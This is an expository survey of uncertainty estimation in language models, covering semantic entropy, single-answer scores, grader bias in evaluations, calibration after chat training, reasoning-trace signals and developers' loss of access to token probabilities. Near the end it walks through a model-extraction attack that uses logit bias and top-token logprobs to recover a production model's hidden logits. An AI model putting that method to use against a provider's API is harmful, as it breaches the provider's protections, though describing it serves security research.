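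*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), the *Nature* paper that made the method widely known, tested it on six open models answering in full sentences. The five datasets covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, web searches and maths. Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without the grouping, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's inner layers. The version that only counts samples did about as well as the one that uses token probabilities, so the method also works with models that return only text. The models tested dated from 2023, such as Llama 2, and P(True) improved as the models got larger.

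Sampling takes most of the compute. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers per question, in addition to the one they graded. Grouping ten answers takes at most 45 comparisons, and usually far fewer, because each new answer is compared with only one member of each existing group. Longer texts take more compute. When they applied the method to biographies written by GPT-4, they could not just resample each sentence, since one version might describe the person's family and the next their profession. Instead, they split the text into claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question.

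Grouping answers by meaning can also go wrong. Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998" when asked what date the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The software put these in different groups, so semantic entropy flagged a correct answer.

A more serious limitation is that semantic entropy detects only errors that vary from sample to sample. Farquhar and colleagues call these errors confabulations. In their example, a model is asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a different one. If a model has learned a misconception, all ten samples will repeat it, and the semantic entropy will be zero, as it would be for a well-known fact. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not address such errors or systematic failures of reasoning. They argue that the method's success shows that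 confabulations make up a large share of mistakes. That may be true of the models they tested, but the share could be different in a model that makes fewer random errors.

### The case for a single answer

Sampling ten extra answers may not be worthwhile. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024) argue in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* for using the product of the token probabilities, if the developer computes it for the model's most probable answer and does not normalise it for length.

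Their argument starts from scoring rules, which are formulas for grading a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score is one. Each scoring rule implies a measure of uncertainty, namely the penalty to expect when the outcomes follow the forecast. With the logarithmic rule, which charges −ln p for an outcome of probability p, the expected penalty is the entropy over all possible texts. Estimating it requires many samples. With the zero-one rule, which charges 1 unless the outcome is the one that the forecast ranked highest, the expected penalty is

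1 − P(the most probable text | x)

This depends on one text only. Finding that text exactly would still mean searching through every possible answer, so Aichberger and colleagues approximate it by taking the most probable token at each position, which is called greedy decoding. The score is the negative logarithm of the product:

G-NLL = −Σₜ ln maxᵥ p(v | x, tokens before t)

If "The capital is Paris" is the greedy answer and has probability 0.26, its G-NLL is −ln 0.26, or about 1.35. In simulations with a 20-token vocabulary and four-token texts, small enough to check every possible text, greedy decoding usually found a text almost as probable as the most likely one. Estimates of the entropy varied widely, even with several samples.

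Aichberger and colleagues compared G-NLL with five entropy-based scores on six models and three sets of questions. The strongest of the five on average was semantic entropy in the version that only counts samples. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the models:

| Answers and grader | G-NLL, one answer | Semantic entropy, ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Short phrases, graded by word overlap | 0.83 | 0.81 |
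| Short phrases, graded by a language model | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Full sentences, graded by a language model | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| All settings | 0.721 | 0.707 |

G-NLL was the best score in 13 of 18 settings. Its lead is small, but it needs at most a tenth of the samples, and the developer often generates the greedy answer anyway. The low figures for full sentences are consistent with the earlier point about filler, since nearly every token in a short phrase carries part of the answer. These figures are far below the 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues reported for semantic entropy on sentences. The two groups used different models and graders, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

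One objection to using only the most probable answer is that its probability doesn't show how the rest is distributed. If it is 0.5, the other half could belong to one serious rival or to a hundred unlikely variants. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, generate ten answers and keep the K most probable, dropping any that fall below a cut-off. Their score adds up the entropy terms of those K answers and treats all the remaining probability as if it belonged to answers as likely as the K-th, which gives a lower bound on the true entropy. Across 15 combinations of model and dataset, the average AUROC was 0.739, against 0.715 for the single most probable answer. Most of the improvement came from a few combinations, and the two figures were identical for three of the 15. The method also needs about 100 graded answers to set the cut-off, and it loses the main advantage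 of G-NLL, which needs only one generated answer.

### When the test favours a score

Differences of one or two hundredths in AUROC mean little if the labels used to compute it are unreliable. Researchers must first label each answer right or wrong, and for free text, many studies have done this with ROUGE-L, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" gets 1.0, "The capital is Paris" gets 0.40 and "The capital of France is Paris" gets 0.29. Kuhn and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both counted answers above 0.3 as correct, so the last answer would count as wrong. Other studies have used a threshold of 0.5, under which both full sentences would count as wrong.

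The product also gives long answers low confidence, so when the grader wrongly rejects a long answer, the score appears to have predicted an error. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) proves that such a shared bias systematically distorts the AUROC. Random grading errors do less harm, because they pull every AUROC towards 0.5. In the formula Ielanskyi and colleagues give, an AUROC of A becomes A(1 − 2q) + q if the grader flips a share q of the labels at random. With 10% of labels flipped, 0.80 drops to 0.74 and 0.70 drops to 0.66, so the better score still ranks higher, but errors that depend on length can change the ranking.

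Santilli and colleagues evaluated eight scores with seven graders, on four models and four datasets, and found that the ranking of the scores changed with the grader. They also included answer length as a score. It was competitive with the actual uncertainty methods under graders that compare wording, but came last when a language model did the grading. Four people each marked 450 answers, and the language-model graders agreed with them best. A version of ROUGE-L that ignores answer length did better than the usual one, but a model could exploit it by listing several answers that include the right one.

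Santilli and colleagues recommend using a language model to judge whether answers are correct, after checking its judgments against human labels. They warn that if the same model also produces the uncertainty score, the judge's errors may correlate with the score's. The choice of judge can matter far more than the choice of score. In Aichberger and colleagues' results, judging the same short answers with a language model instead of word overlap lowered the AUROC of G-NLL from 0.83 to 0.72 and narrowed its lead over semantic entropy.

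Ielanskyi and colleagues, a team that includes all three developers of G-NLL, showed how easily a researcher could make a score look better by choosing the grader. For each score, they picked the grader that favored it most and counted how often the score ranked in the top three. Minimum token probability rose from 12.5% of datasets to 50%, G-NLL from about 38% to 69%, and answer length from 31% to 56%. The 31% for answer length is an average over several language-model judges, so length probably carries some real information about errors, on top of the bias that Santilli and colleagues found.

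A single judge is also noisy. Its verdicts depend on the prompt, the model and the random draw. Ielanskyi and colleagues estimate that this can give the AUROC on a single dataset a standard deviation of up to 0.04, which is more than the gap between G-NLL and semantic entropy. Averaging over many datasets reduces the noise, but not a judge's consistent errors. Ielanskyi and colleagues suggest averaging the AUROCs from several different judges, with little benefit beyond about ten, or using tasks with an exact check, such as code that must pass software tests. No score was best on all their tasks, and simple scores were often competitive.

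AUROC also doesn't take into account the threshold that a failure detector needs. Bakman and colleagues tested 19 scores. For each score, they set a threshold to catch a target share of wrong answers on one dataset, measured the share it caught on another, and averaged the difference over all possible targets. When Llama 3 answered trivia questions and the threshold was set on other trivia questions, most scores missed the target by less than 5 percentage points. When the threshold was set on maths problems instead, the geometric mean missed by 10 points, semantic entropy by 7 and P(True) by 26. A developer aiming to catch 80% of the errors with P(True) might then catch only slightly more than half.

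Typos and earlier chat messages had little effect on how well most scores ranked answers. Instructing the model to be confident and avoid hesitation worsened the rankings more, especially for scores based on GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities. Companies routinely put instructions about tone into their prompts, so a threshold may stop working when those instructions change.

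## Do token probabilities still track correctness after chat training and long reasoning?

In 2022 there was good evidence that a language model's token probabilities matched its accuracy, at least when each answer was a single token. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested base models (models trained only to predict text) with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities of the letters were well calibrated. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. But when the team replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both became much worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

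P(True) can also score free text, but the results were more mixed. It was poorly calibrated and mostly close to 0.5 without solved examples in the prompt, but reasonably well calibrated with 20. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them helped with short answers, but less with code and worked maths. A model's own mistakes are probably harder for it to catch than other people's, because it only produces answers to which it already assigns a fairly high probability.

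The team also tried to predict success before the model had answered at all. Their score, P(IK), stands for the probability that "I know" the answer. It comes from an extra output layer, which they trained together with the model on 30 sampled answers per question. If 20 of the 30 were right, the target was two thirds. These are the AUROCs for the largest model:

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, last words and code |
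|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Neither version was trained on GSM8K, so the last row shows that some of the ability carries over to a new task. Calibration carried over less well. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) was low for nearly every last-word question, including those the model could answer. P(IK) may also partly measure how hard a question is for any model. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with different training data and found that each model's P(IK) predicted that model's success only somewhat better than it predicted the other's.

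### Why post-training makes models overconfident

Most people use language models as chat assistants, which have gone through post-training. This often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. Calibration plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) show that GPT-4's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions before post-training, but were clearly less well calibrated afterwards. *DiCal* (2026) reports the same pattern in a smaller open model, Llama 3.1 8B. The base model was well calibrated on such questions, but its post-trained versions were significantly overconfident.

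A simple calculation shows why rewards have this effect. Suppose that, among questions that look alike to the model, answer A is right for 70% and answer B for the other 30%. Let p be the probability the model gives to A. Pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text, minimises the average loss

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.7, the true frequency. Now suppose that training instead gives one point for each right answer. The average reward is

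0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

which is highest at p = 1. The model earns most by always answering A, even though A is wrong 30% of the time. Developers usually penalise large departures from the base model, which keeps the probabilities from going all the way to 1, but the push is in that direction.

Temperature scaling can sometimes correct the miscalibration caused by RLHF. Kadavath and colleagues tested an RLHF version of their model that looked badly miscalibrated. Dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three sets of questions. RLHF had therefore had roughly the same effect as raising every probability to the power of 2.5 and rescaling the results to add up to one. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that temperature scaling cannot fix.

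The chat format may also contribute. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested post-trained models only in chat format, so they could not separate the effect of training from that of the format. According to the evidence review in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. This matters for P(True) because a developer can present the same answer either way.

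### Overconfident scores can still rank answers

Sharpening leaves the ranking intact if it affects every question in the same way. With two possible answers, raising the probabilities to the power of 2.5 has this effect:

| Probability of the top answer before | After |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 0.70 | 0.89 |
| 0.90 | 0.996 |

If chat training sharpens the model's probabilities equally across questions, they become too high, but their order and the AUROC don't change. The ranking gets worse when training sharpens the probabilities more on some questions than on others. It can also get worse when raters prefer a persuasive wrong answer, because training may then make that answer more probable than the right one.

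Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested how much of the ranking survives in practice. They gave 14 chat models multiple-choice questions from five datasets and used the probability of the chosen letter as the score. Most models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate models were no better calibrated than the rest. But discrimination did improve with accuracy, with a correlation of 0.83. Six of the models show the range:

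| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41% | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58% | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67% | 0.76 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69% | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 0.82 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87% | 0.86 |

Mixtral and GPT-3.5 Turbo were about equally accurate, but their uncertainty scores differed widely in quality, so accuracy alone does not guarantee a useful score. A developer can still use an overconfident score by using examples to set the threshold below which the model declines to answer. Plaut and colleagues did this with only 20 labelled questions. When wrong answers lost one or two points and declining to answer lost none, the models' total points improved substantially.

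Calibration error also varies between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time on answers to which it gave an average probability of 0.96. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time on answers to which it gave a similar probability.

### Calibration over meanings

All these results concern single-letter answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested free-text answers. For each question, they sampled 50 answers at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning. The confidence score was the share of samples in the largest group, and the answer counted as right if that group's meaning was right. Like semantic entropy, this score is a form of resampling agreement. They ran more than 650 experiments on models with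 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions.

Base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were nearly always well calibrated, and small models were about as well calibrated as large ones. Post-trained models were often overconfident, though the kind of post-training mattered. A version of Mistral 7B trained on example answers stayed fairly close to the base model's calibration. The next version was much less well calibrated. It had also been trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers.

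Nakkiran and colleagues explain this with the training loss. If a base model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning across a group of questions but is right only 60% of the time, training could lower the loss by shifting some probability away from every wording of that meaning. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower the loss. Training on example answers uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, but preference training does not.

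Training can find the adjustment only if the model can estimate, before it writes the first token, how its answers will be distributed. That is plausible for a question about the capital of France, but less so for a maths problem that takes twenty lines of working. This part of the explanation is a partly proved conjecture, and the experiments support it. When base models wrote out their reasoning on maths problems, they lost their calibration and became underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but many samples gave a different one. Post-trained models that reasoned first were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on harder competition problems.

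### What a reasoning trace does to the answer's probability

A more basic problem is that a model can give a wrong final answer a high probability because its reasoning trace already contains that answer. Suppose a model is asked the cost of four £3 pens with 25% off, which is £9. It might write that four pens cost £12, that a quarter of 12 is 4, and that 12 − 4 = 8. When it then writes "The answer is £", the next token is almost certain to be "8", perhaps with a probability of 0.99, because the number is already in the text. The mistake was in calculating a quarter of 12, two steps earlier. After a correct trace, "9" would have an equally high probability.

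In symbols, the probability of answer a to question x is a sum over all the traces c that the model could write:

P(a | x) = Σ P(c | x) · P(a | x, c)

The final token's probability is only P(a | x, c), the probability of the answer given the one trace the model happened to write. If 70% of traces lead to 9 and 30% to 8, the model's overall probability for 9 is about 0.70, but the final token has a probability of about 0.99 whichever trace the model writes. To estimate the overall probability, a developer has to sample several traces.

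A model's answer can become fixed well before its reasoning trace ends. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) cut off the traces of two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models at successive points, prompted for an answer, and measured the probability of the correct one. This probability often rose in a sudden jump. Phrases beginning with "wait" tended to revise the reasoning before the jump and mostly re-checked an already fixed answer after it. Text that reads like doubt may therefore have little effect on the outcome.

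Such words still carry some information about whether the answer is correct. One of the models, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, gave "Wait" an average probability of 15% at the start of a new paragraph in traces that ended in a correct answer, and 26% in traces that ended in a wrong one. The jump itself can't be used as a detector because measuring it requires the correct answer.

### Reading uncertainty from the whole trace

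When the final token reveals little, earlier tokens may be more informative. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, looked for two patterns. In a committed failure, the model settles on a wrong path early, so the first part of the trace should predict failure better than the whole trace. In a failure with persistent uncertainty, the model remains unsure throughout, so the whole trace should predict best.

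They tested models from the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 up to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro on school maths, competition maths, graduate-level science and coding. At every token they computed five measures, including the entropy and the gap between the two most probable tokens. They then took the mean and maximum of each measure over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. They trained a simple classifier to predict failure from these ten numbers, and compared its area under the precision-recall curve on each opening section with that on the full trace.

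Of 23 combinations of model and dataset, some limited to one level of difficulty, 14 fitted the committed pattern and nine the persistent one. This count overstates the evidence for two distinct kinds of failure. A combination counted as committed if some opening section beat the full trace, so all 14 showed a positive difference by definition. Choosing the best of several opening sections also favours the opening over the full trace. The opening's pooled advantage was only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. The confidence interval excluded zero for only a few combinations, most clearly for Gemma 4 31B on coding problems.

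In theory, resampling agreement should miss committed failures, as it misses other repeated mistakes. Thoria and colleagues compared the two approaches for three models on 198 science questions, with 15 completions each. The token measures from one trace scored about 0.42 and resampling agreement about 0.78. Agreement was also clearly better for Gemma, the only one of the three with the committed pattern. Adding the token measures to agreement raised its score by 0.026 to 0.045, too little to be certain of with so few questions. The approach also needs a fair number of failures to learn from, so Thoria and colleagues had to leave out one Qwen model on GSM8K, which got only 1.1% of the problems wrong.

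Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, treated uncertainty as a curve over the trace. They calculated the entropy at each token, the quantity p(1 − p) for the chosen token, and a measure based on how much the token's probability would change if the model's parameters changed slightly. They also computed all three for the final answer at each point in the trace. Each curve became five numbers: its average near the beginning, middle and end, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. A classifier used the resulting 30 numbers to predict whether the answer was right. They trained a separate one for each model and dataset, with these AUROCs:

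| Model | GSM8K | ProntoQA (logic problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.783 | 0.799 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.758 | 0.550 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.807 | 0.519 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen, 1.5B | 0.786 | 0.672 |
| Qwen 3, 0.6B | 0.727 | 0.657 |

On GSM8K, the classifiers reached an AUROC of up to 0.801 using only the first 300 tokens. A full solution to a school maths problem can be about that short, so this may not give much early warning. On ProntoQA, the classifiers for two of the five models performed close to chance. All five models are small, and each classifier needs labelled traces from its own model and task.

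Incorrect traces usually had higher uncertainty throughout, but the shape of the uncertainty curve was a less reliable sign of correctness. The curve was straighter for correct traces in Llama 3.1, but straighter for incorrect ones in the reasoning models. The paper is inconsistent about which curve falls more steeply, since it is the one for correct traces in the abstract and results but the one for incorrect traces in the discussion. Parameter-based uncertainty about the final answer was lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

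Token probabilities may miss information that exists inside the network. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained a small classifier on the last-layer activations from which two 8-billion-parameter models compute token probabilities, recorded as the models solved maths problems. After four tokens of reasoning, the classifier predicted success with an AUROC of 0.84. The best AUROC from combining token entropy with trace length was 0.59. Part of the difference probably reflects question difficulty, since the test mixed easy and hard problems and the classifier's AUROC fell to 0.77 among the easy ones and 0.72 among the hard ones. David stopped every solution at 512 tokens, so some of the failures may be solutions that were cut off before they finished.

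### When falling entropy means progress

*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model's uncertainty can fall as it reasons without the model getting closer to the right answer. Uncertainty here means the entropy of the model's probabilities over possible final answers, given the reasoning so far. Many of these methods assume that when uncertainty falls, the model is getting closer to the right answer.

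Their counterexample has two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and the model starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. It then writes one of two reasoning steps, each with a probability of one half. After the first, the right answer has a probability of 0.9. After the second, it has a probability of 0.1. The entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 in both cases, because the model now strongly favours one answer. The gain in information about the right answer is the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, so the average gain is

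½ ln(0.9 / 0.5) + ½ ln(0.1 / 0.5) = ½ ln 0.36 ≈ −0.51

Entropy is certain to fall, but the expected gain is negative. The average probability of the right answer is still 0.5, but the drop to 0.1 lowers the log probability more than the rise to 0.9 raises it. Someone who saw only the entropy could not tell the good step from the bad one.

For falling entropy to signal correctness, an extra condition must hold, which Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues call the stepwise informativeness assumption. Among the steps that reduce entropy, the average gain for the right answer must be positive:

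E[gain at step k | entropy falls at step k] ≥ εₖ > 0

A small change to the example satisfies it. Suppose the right answer starts with a probability of 0.7, and the next step either raises this to 0.9 (with probability 0.6) or lowers it to 0.4 (with probability 0.4). The average is still 0.7. The good step lowers the entropy from 0.61 to 0.33, while the bad step raises it to 0.67. A fall in entropy here means progress, because the right answer was the more likely one from the start and the bad step increased the uncertainty. If the wrong answer had started out more likely, a fall in entropy could instead mean that the wrong answer was becoming even more likely.

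Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues did not test the assumption directly, which would have taken too much computation. Instead, they stopped traces at regular points, sampled 16 continuations from each, and measured whether the entropy of the answers fell as the right answer became more probable. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always went together. They tested 16 models on four datasets, including GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems:

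| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | −0.32 | −0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, base | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, post-trained | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 7B | 0.80 | −0.77 |

Post-training usually strengthened the link between token probabilities and correctness, even though it tends to make the probabilities overconfident. Both can be true because a model can move towards the right answer as it reasons and still overestimate its chance of being right. In a separate experiment, the correlation rose from negative to positive as a small base model was trained on worked GSM8K solutions.

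The correlation weakened or reversed when problems were too hard for the model. The distilled DeepSeek model had one of the strongest correlations on GSM8K and the most negative on MATH, although a limit of 600 tokens per trace may have cut off many of its longer solutions.

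## Why did developers stop relying on these scores?

Some developers used uncertainty scores with earlier language models and lost access to them when they moved to newer ones. It is less clear that agent developers ever relied on them. No survey seems to have counted users before and after agents became common, so the evidence comes from product documentation, forum posts and one detailed study of working agents.

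### What developers use now

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed developers online between April and November 2025. Of the 86 survey respondents who described an agent in production or in a pilot, 31 reported how they check its work. People check the output of 74% of these 31 agents, a model judge (a language model prompted to grade output) checks 52%, and fixed rules check 42%. Many teams use more than one method. With 31 answers, a figure near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, and the respondents probably came disproportionately from the researchers' own networks. The main results don't report how many teams use scores based on the agent's own token probabilities or stated confidence.

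At least two of the interviewed teams do use a confidence score, but it comes from the judge. The judge rates its confidence in each response. Experts then review the responses with low ratings and a random sample of those with high ratings. One of these teams runs an agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval. This resembles Chow's character reader, except that a second model supplies the confidence.

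At least one commercial agent has built-in confidence ratings. Cognition's *Devin 2.1* (2025) reports that the company's coding agent, Devin, rates its confidence green, yellow or red at the start of a session, after making a plan, and whenever it answers a question about the code. If the rating is not green, Devin asks clarifying questions. It also waits for approval when it is unsure of its plan. Customers can have Devin rate a list of requests before any work starts, then assign only the most promising ones.

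Cognition reports that sessions Devin rated green were twice as likely as those it rated red to end in a merged pull request, meaning a code change that the customer accepted into the project. It gives no sample size and does not explain how Devin produces the rating. The same ratio is also possible whether the rating separates successes from failures well or poorly. If half the sessions are green and half are red, success rates of 20% and 10% give an AUROC of 0.60, while rates of 90% and 45% give 0.76. The rating may also affect the result, since a customer who sees red may give up sooner. Cognition's documentation advises customers to choose tasks that are easy to verify, ideally by checking that the automated tests pass.

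Other developers make their own scores. In OpenAI's *Confidence scoring and skill hardening with Codex* (2026), a user of the company's coding agent describes a confidence score he created and combines with human review. Examples like these prove that some people want a score, but they don't prove that the demand is widespread.

Research interest has clearly grown. Lin and colleagues searched five large collections of papers and selected 120 on uncertainty in language models and agents. Almost none of the work from before 2024 is about agents, but a distinct wave of agent papers appeared in 2025 and grew rapidly into 2026. Part of this growth probably reflects the general boom in agent research, since the count includes no comparison with other topics. Still, the count shows that the field as a whole did not lose interest.

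Much of the earlier research gave developers little reason to adopt a score. *From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 methods meant to help users decide when to trust a language model. Of the 22 benchmarks that at least two of the papers used, 15 had a fixed set of possible answers. Seventeen tested factual questions or common sense, but factual questions made up only 6.3% of requests in one large collection of real chatbot conversations. None of the benchmarks involved decisions with serious consequences, and few papers tested whether a score helped people make better decisions. The review leaves out fully autonomous agents, for which there was even less evidence at the time.

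### Which models still return token probabilities?

Some developers lost the scores because the provider stopped supplying the data. In the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer reports having to remove logprobs from an application after switching from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, and asks whether anyone has another way to score confidence.

Commercial monitoring tools also depended on logprobs. Galileo, which sells software for evaluating AI applications, documents an uncertainty metric equal to the highest token-level uncertainty in a response, and suggests setting a threshold to flag or reject responses. The metric works only when the model's provider supplies logprobs, and the documentation lists old OpenAI models such as text-davinci-003.

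OpenAI's restrictions on logprobs now depend on whether the model reasons before answering. *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the logprob settings unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so neither can return logprobs. Some cheaper models in the family offer it, but developers who want logprobs from them have to give up the reasoning that helps with difficult tasks.

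*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) says that Anthropic never offered logprobs for Claude. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which describes how to send requests written for OpenAI's software to Claude, lists both logprob settings as "Ignored". A developer who asks for probabilities therefore gets an answer without them and no error message.

Google introduced logprobs on its Vertex AI cloud service and then withdrew them from newer models. When the feature launched in July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) recommended using it to detect errors, as developers had long done with classifiers. In Dong's example, Gemini sorts the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot" into positive, negative or neutral. The logprob of "Neutral" is −0.0214, a probability of 98%, so the answer would pass a 90% threshold. Dong also suggests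 sending a case to a person if the two most probable labels have similar logprobs.

Developers in the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* report that requests that had worked before began returning an error. On Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, another developer, J_Kvt, asked whether this was a bug or a deliberate decision. The reply was that the interface was working as intended and no longer returned logprobs for the Gemini 3 series.

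Several Chinese models still provide them. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists the limits for DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, which appear here alongside the American models:

| Models | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not available |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off, if at all |
| Claude | Not available |
| Gemini 2.5 | Available on Vertex AI from July 2025 |
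| Gemini 3 series | Withdrawn |
| DeepSeek | Up to 20 candidates per token, with possible limits for reasoning models |
| Qwen | Up to 5 candidates per token for supported models |
| Kimi, hosted by Cloudflare | Up to 20 candidates per token |

Broader surveys also found that only some providers and models return token scores. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) found that eight of 14 major providers returned them in practice. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested the models on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many providers. They got logprobs from 23% of the endpoints they could reach, including GPT-4.1 and all the available models from xAI. An endpoint is one provider's version of one model, so this percentage isn't directly comparable with the count of providers.

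Many agent developers preferred models that did not return logprobs. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 used closed models, and ten named Claude or OpenAI's o3. OpenAI did not return logprobs for its reasoning models, including o3, so at least half of the teams used a model without them. A team that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can read every logit, but only three teams used open models. They did so to avoid high costs at large volumes or to comply with rules against sharing sensitive data.

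Even a developer with access may not get a stable score. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, and the logprobs of the possible next tokens kept fluctuating. They also monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and detected likely changes in the models or the software that ran them. They found nine changes across 14 endpoints at one provider, Fireworks. A developer who set a threshold before such a change might need to retest it but not know that anything had changed.

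### Do companies withhold them to prevent copying?

OpenAI's guide, Anthropic's list and the reply on Google's forum all leave the restriction unexplained. The companies plausibly want to prevent copying, because researchers have used token probabilities to work out confidential details of commercial models.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) shows how logits can reveal part of a model. A language model computes its logits by multiplying an internal list of numbers by a large matrix. If that list has 4,000 numbers, the logits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can vary in only 4,000 independent ways. Someone who collects the complete logits for enough prompts can therefore work out the length of the list and, up to a change of coordinates, the matrix.

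No company was known to return complete logits, but many returned the logprobs of the top few tokens and let users add a number, called a logit bias, to the logit of any token they chose. OpenAI accepted values from −100 to 100. With a large enough bias b, an unlikely token i appears among the top few, and the attacker can compare it with a token r that was already there:

uᵢ − uᵣ = logprobᵢ − logprobᵣ − b

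Suppose the bias is 20, and the logprobs come back as −0.5 for the unlikely token and −1 for the other. The unlikely token's original logit was then 19.5 below the other token's. Repeating this for every token recovers all the differences between logits, which is enough for the attack.

A company could have blocked this method by removing the logit bias and keeping the logprobs. Withholding logprobs also does little to stop someone from copying a model's abilities. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to transfer a Qwen3 model's mathematical ability to another model. Training on the top few token scores recovered 12% of the ability, and training on the complete logits recovered 56%. Training on text generated by the first model, which is what customers buy even when logprobs are withheld, recovered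 96%.

OpenAI's guide gives another reason to doubt that copying is the full explanation. When reasoning is on, OpenAI tells developers to remove logprobs, the temperature setting and a related sampling control. The last two don't return probabilities, so OpenAI may just support fewer options for its reasoning models.

### Why stated confidence didn't replace them

A developer without access to logprobs can still ask the model how sure it is, but for several years the results of research on this method were mostly discouraging. A 2024 benchmark study by Xiong and colleagues, summarized by Hsiao, found that language models were systematically overconfident when they stated a probability. Later work found that the stated numbers cluster on a few round values, which makes it hard to tell outputs apart by their scores.

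The ten invented runs from the first section show how this clustering makes the scores less useful. Suppose the model gives 0.9 for runs A to E and 0.8 for runs F to J, instead of ten different numbers. Of the 24 pairs of a success and a failure, twelve are in the right order and ten are ties, so the AUROC drops from 0.79 to 0.71. The average confidence is 0.85, although only 60% of the runs succeeded. A failure detector also loses most of its possible thresholds. Apart from flagging every run or none, it can only flag F to J, which catches three of the four failures and raises two false alarms.

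Model judges had a similar problem when they graded text on a scale from 1 to 5, because they kept choosing the same few grades. A 2023 method called G-Eval used token probabilities to get around it. It multiplies each possible grade by its probability and adds up the results:

score = Σ (grade × probability of that grade)

If the judge assigns probabilities of 0.1 to a score of 3, 0.6 to a 4 and 0.3 to a 5, the weighted average is 4.2. Another answer might average 3.8, even though the judge would write "4" for both. Results like these led to the usual advice to prefer logprobs, but developers could follow it only with models that returned them.

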